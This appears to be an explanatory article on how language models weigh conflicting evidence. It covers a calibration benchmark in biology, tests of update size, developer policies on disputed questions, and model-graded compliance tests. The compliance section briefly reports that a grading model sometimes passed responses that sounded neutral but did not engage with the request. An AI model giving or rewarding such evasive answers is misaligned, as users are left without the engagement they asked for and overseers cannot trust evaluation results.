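Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were usefully good at ranking hypotheses, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. Given a random pair of one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they assigned the supported one the higher probability about three times in four. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than the score from always answering 0.50. Their stated probabilities were systematically too low, which worsened their Brier scores by roughly as much as their ranking ability improved them.

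Some of this penalty comes from the 50:50 design. In real data, most pairs of drugs and genes probably show no large effect, so a low starting probability is reasonable for anyone who doesn't know how the researchers picked the hypotheses. Igoe and colleagues checked this by telling the models to start from 0.50. Calibration improved modestly, but the models became worse at ranking. Fitting a correction to the stated probabilities afterwards improved calibration much more and left the ranking unchanged, but it requires labelled cases from the same task.

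The researchers then trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The first states a probability immediately and is trained with the squared reward derived above. The second is trained with the same reward but writes out its reasoning before stating a probability. The third is a classifier, which outputs a single number instead of text and is trained with a logarithmic loss.

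The classifier did best overall, with a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820. The two versions that state probabilities in text had the smallest calibration error, at 0.032 compared with the classifier's 0.066. Reasoning helped the original model, but after training, the version without reasoning was marginally better.

Igoe and most of his colleagues work at Edison Scientific, the company that built the trained models, called Ibis0. They have released the data, code and model weights, so others can check the results. Ibis0 also had an advantage because it trained on 96,000 practice cases, and the assistants had none. It is fair to conclude that this kind of training works on this task, but not that Ibis0 is generally better than Opus 5 at judging biology questions.

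The company's interest matters more for the claim that Ibis0 can choose experiments 2.5 times as efficiently as the best leading assistant. The test used a selection method built on Ibis0, which picked the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. Its first choice gained 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062 bits when the researchers asked a model to choose directly. But they measured the gain by how much the Ibis0 classifier's uncertainty fell, which favours a method designed to reduce that uncertainty. When they instead measured the probability given to the correct conclusion, the method was only slightly ahead of Opus 5. Ibis0 also did no better than the other models when asked to choose directly.

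### Testing whether updates are too large

Because the evidence arrives one result at a time, Igoe and colleagues could also test how far each result should have moved the model. They express each change as a weight of evidence,

w = log-odds after the result − log-odds before it,

and measure it in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them.

If a model's updates are the right size, hypotheses that have just gained ten decibans should have ten times the odds of being supported as hypotheses whose probability hardly moved. To check this, the researchers sorted the updates into five groups by size and calculated the actual odds of support in each group. They compared only updates that began from similar probabilities, so that the starting point would not affect the result. They then fitted a line to the actual odds, in decibans, against the update, w. The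 line's slope, β, is ideally 1. If hypotheses that gain ten decibans have only twice the odds of support, the slope is about 0.3 and the updates are more than three times too large.

Every model had a slope below 1. The original Qwen3, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13. When a model with that slope raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.86, the increase should be only to about 0.56, based on the outcomes. The best of the trained versions had a slope of 0.89 and was the only model whose margin of error included 1. The two assistants had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89.

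The classifier scored only 0.41, even though it had the best Brier score. Its errors may partly cancel as evidence accumulates, since an oversized increase can follow an oversized decrease. Final forecasts alone can therefore be a poor guide to how a model weighs evidence. A model that overreacts gives earlier evidence too little weight relative to the latest result. The coin experiments found the same fault in several large models, although not in every format.

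Random noise can also lower the slope, β. If a model's stated probability varies at random from one prompt to the next, the variation counts as an update but doesn't predict the outcome. Some of the apparent overreaction may therefore be noise.

Two further tests kept the evidence fixed and changed only its arrangement. In the first, the order of the results should have made no difference, but the classifier gave early results slightly too much influence, by about one deciban. In the second, a supporting and an opposing result together should have shifted the model's log-odds by the sum of their separate effects. The original Qwen3 was off by 7.5 decibans, a factor of more than five in the odds, and the classifier was off by 4.2. The two versions trained to state probabilities in text were off by less than one deciban.

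The models mostly updated in the right direction when a result supported or contradicted a hypothesis. They were much worse at distinguishing relevant from marginal evidence. Even in the trained version that agreed best with the biologists' ranking, the correlation between the size of an update and the relevance of the result was only 0.18 to 0.37. In the drug experiments, every model gave too little weight to results from a different drug with the same mechanism, and Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries than to specific measurements.

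### Calibration transfers but resolution doesn't

Most disputed claims lack thousands of labelled examples, so how useful this training is depends on whether it carries over to new subjects. Igoe and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on two areas of biology and testing it on the third. It kept 70.0% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score in the drug experiments, but only 26.3% in the genetic association studies. They split the score into its parts and found that calibration had transferred, but resolution, the ability to tell better-supported hypotheses from worse ones, had not.

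Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may have transferred because half the hypotheses are true in all three areas. A model that learned only to keep its answers around 0.50 would be calibrated in each of them. In medicine or history, the share of disputed claims that are true may not be one half, and a model trained at that base rate could be badly calibrated where only a tenth of the claims are true.

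The experiments also leave out most of what makes sources conflict in ordinary text, such as rumours, copied reports and deliberate falsehoods. Each piece of evidence is a structured summary of a real measurement. Igoe and colleagues suggest using the same method to test how models respond to conflicts of interest and institutional affiliations. So far, EDB-Bio is evidence that training can improve how a model weighs real measurements, but it does not show that training can teach a model to judge which writers to believe.

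### What developers ask of their assistants

Developers also shape answers to disputed questions through written policies. In *Claude's Constitution*, as it read in June 2026, Anthropic comes closest to asking for the weight of the evidence. It wants Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is in tension with official scientific or government bodies. It also wants Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, to disagree with experts when there is good reason, and not to give vague answers to avoid controversy.

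This policy is attractive because it aims at the truth itself and can correct a mistaken consensus. But it relies on an ability to judge evidence that models have so far shown only in part. An assistant that reads too much into each new result, or mistakes a popular claim for a well-supported one, will sometimes disagree with experts for bad reasons, and most of the many people it talks to can't check its reasoning. Anthropic mentions separate guidance for Claude on weighing search results of differing reliability, which may help.

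Reporting the expert consensus avoids asking the model for a judgement it may be unable to make. It is also easy to test, as the experiments with fact-checks and climate reports showed. It has the same drawbacks as the panel. A model that always defers repeats the experts' errors, and many disputed questions have no agreed set of experts to defer to.

Expert agreement is evidence, so a model can combine it with its own assessment of a claim instead of choosing between them. Suppose experts are right about 90% of yes-or-no claims of some kind, the model's own assessment is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. If both answers are equally likely at the start and the two disagree, the odds that the experts are right are (0.9 × 0.2) to (0.1 × 0.8), or 2.25 to 1. The model should therefore give the experts' answer a probability of about 0.69. Pure deference would give it 0.90, and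 the model's assessment alone would give it 0.20. This calculation assumes independent errors, but a model that learned the subject from the same experts' writings is likely to share their errors, and where it disagrees with them, it may have learned the subject badly. Its disagreement is then weak evidence, and the probability of the experts' answer should stay close to 0.90.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on presenting several views. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* described neutrality and multiple perspectives as central to the February 2025 revision. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company removed most of its detailed style advice but kept objectivity as one of the firmer standards. A user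 or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer this from what it thinks the person wants to hear.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a new example from the spec in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of government agencies. The good answer explains the decision and gives the views of supporters and critics, while the bad one adopts a Democratic slant without saying so.

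Presenting both sides makes sense here because much of the disagreement is about values, and no later event will show who was right. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and, by default, to keep its own opinions on matters such as abortion to itself. Anthropic's reason is that an assistant talking to so many people could make their views more alike. Both companies' policies make balance a default that a developer can turn off, for example to produce one-sided arguments for debate practice.

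The same approach can mislead on a factual dispute. In the example of eighty copied posts and twenty reviews, the evidence gave the claim a probability of about 0.0017. A reader who gets one paragraph for each side, without being told how strong each side's evidence is, could easily conclude that the matter is open. An assistant can avoid this by saying how strong the evidence is for each view, but then it has to weigh that evidence after all. The court case gives little guidance on this harder problem. Mowshowitz makes a broader complaint that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases.

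### How well models comply

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. When OpenAI revised its guidelines in October, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a test of compliance with the Model Spec. One of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and a rubric, and rates a response from 1 to 7. OpenAI converts the median of five ratings to a pass or a fail. The test can detect a response that slants its coverage but not miscalibration, because the grader rates one conversation at a time.

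Anthropic has concentrated on political even-handedness. Since early 2024, it has used reinforcement learning to reward responses that are closer to written traits, such as discussing political topics as objectively and fairly as possible. It measures the result by having a model grade pairs of responses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* repeats the grading on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 in place of Anthropic's own model. The graders differed most on Llama 4's responses, and GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded neutral but did not engage with the request. Model graders are fallible, as panels of experts are. Even two capable graders can disagree about what counts as even-handed, and a model trained against one of them learns that grader's standard.

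None of these tests shows whether an assistant's confidence on disputed facts follows the evidence. EDB-Bio comes closer for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it covers only one task in one science and includes no question on which the public disagrees. Koneru and colleagues tested judgements that a user disputed, but not on Anthropic's or OpenAI's flagship model.
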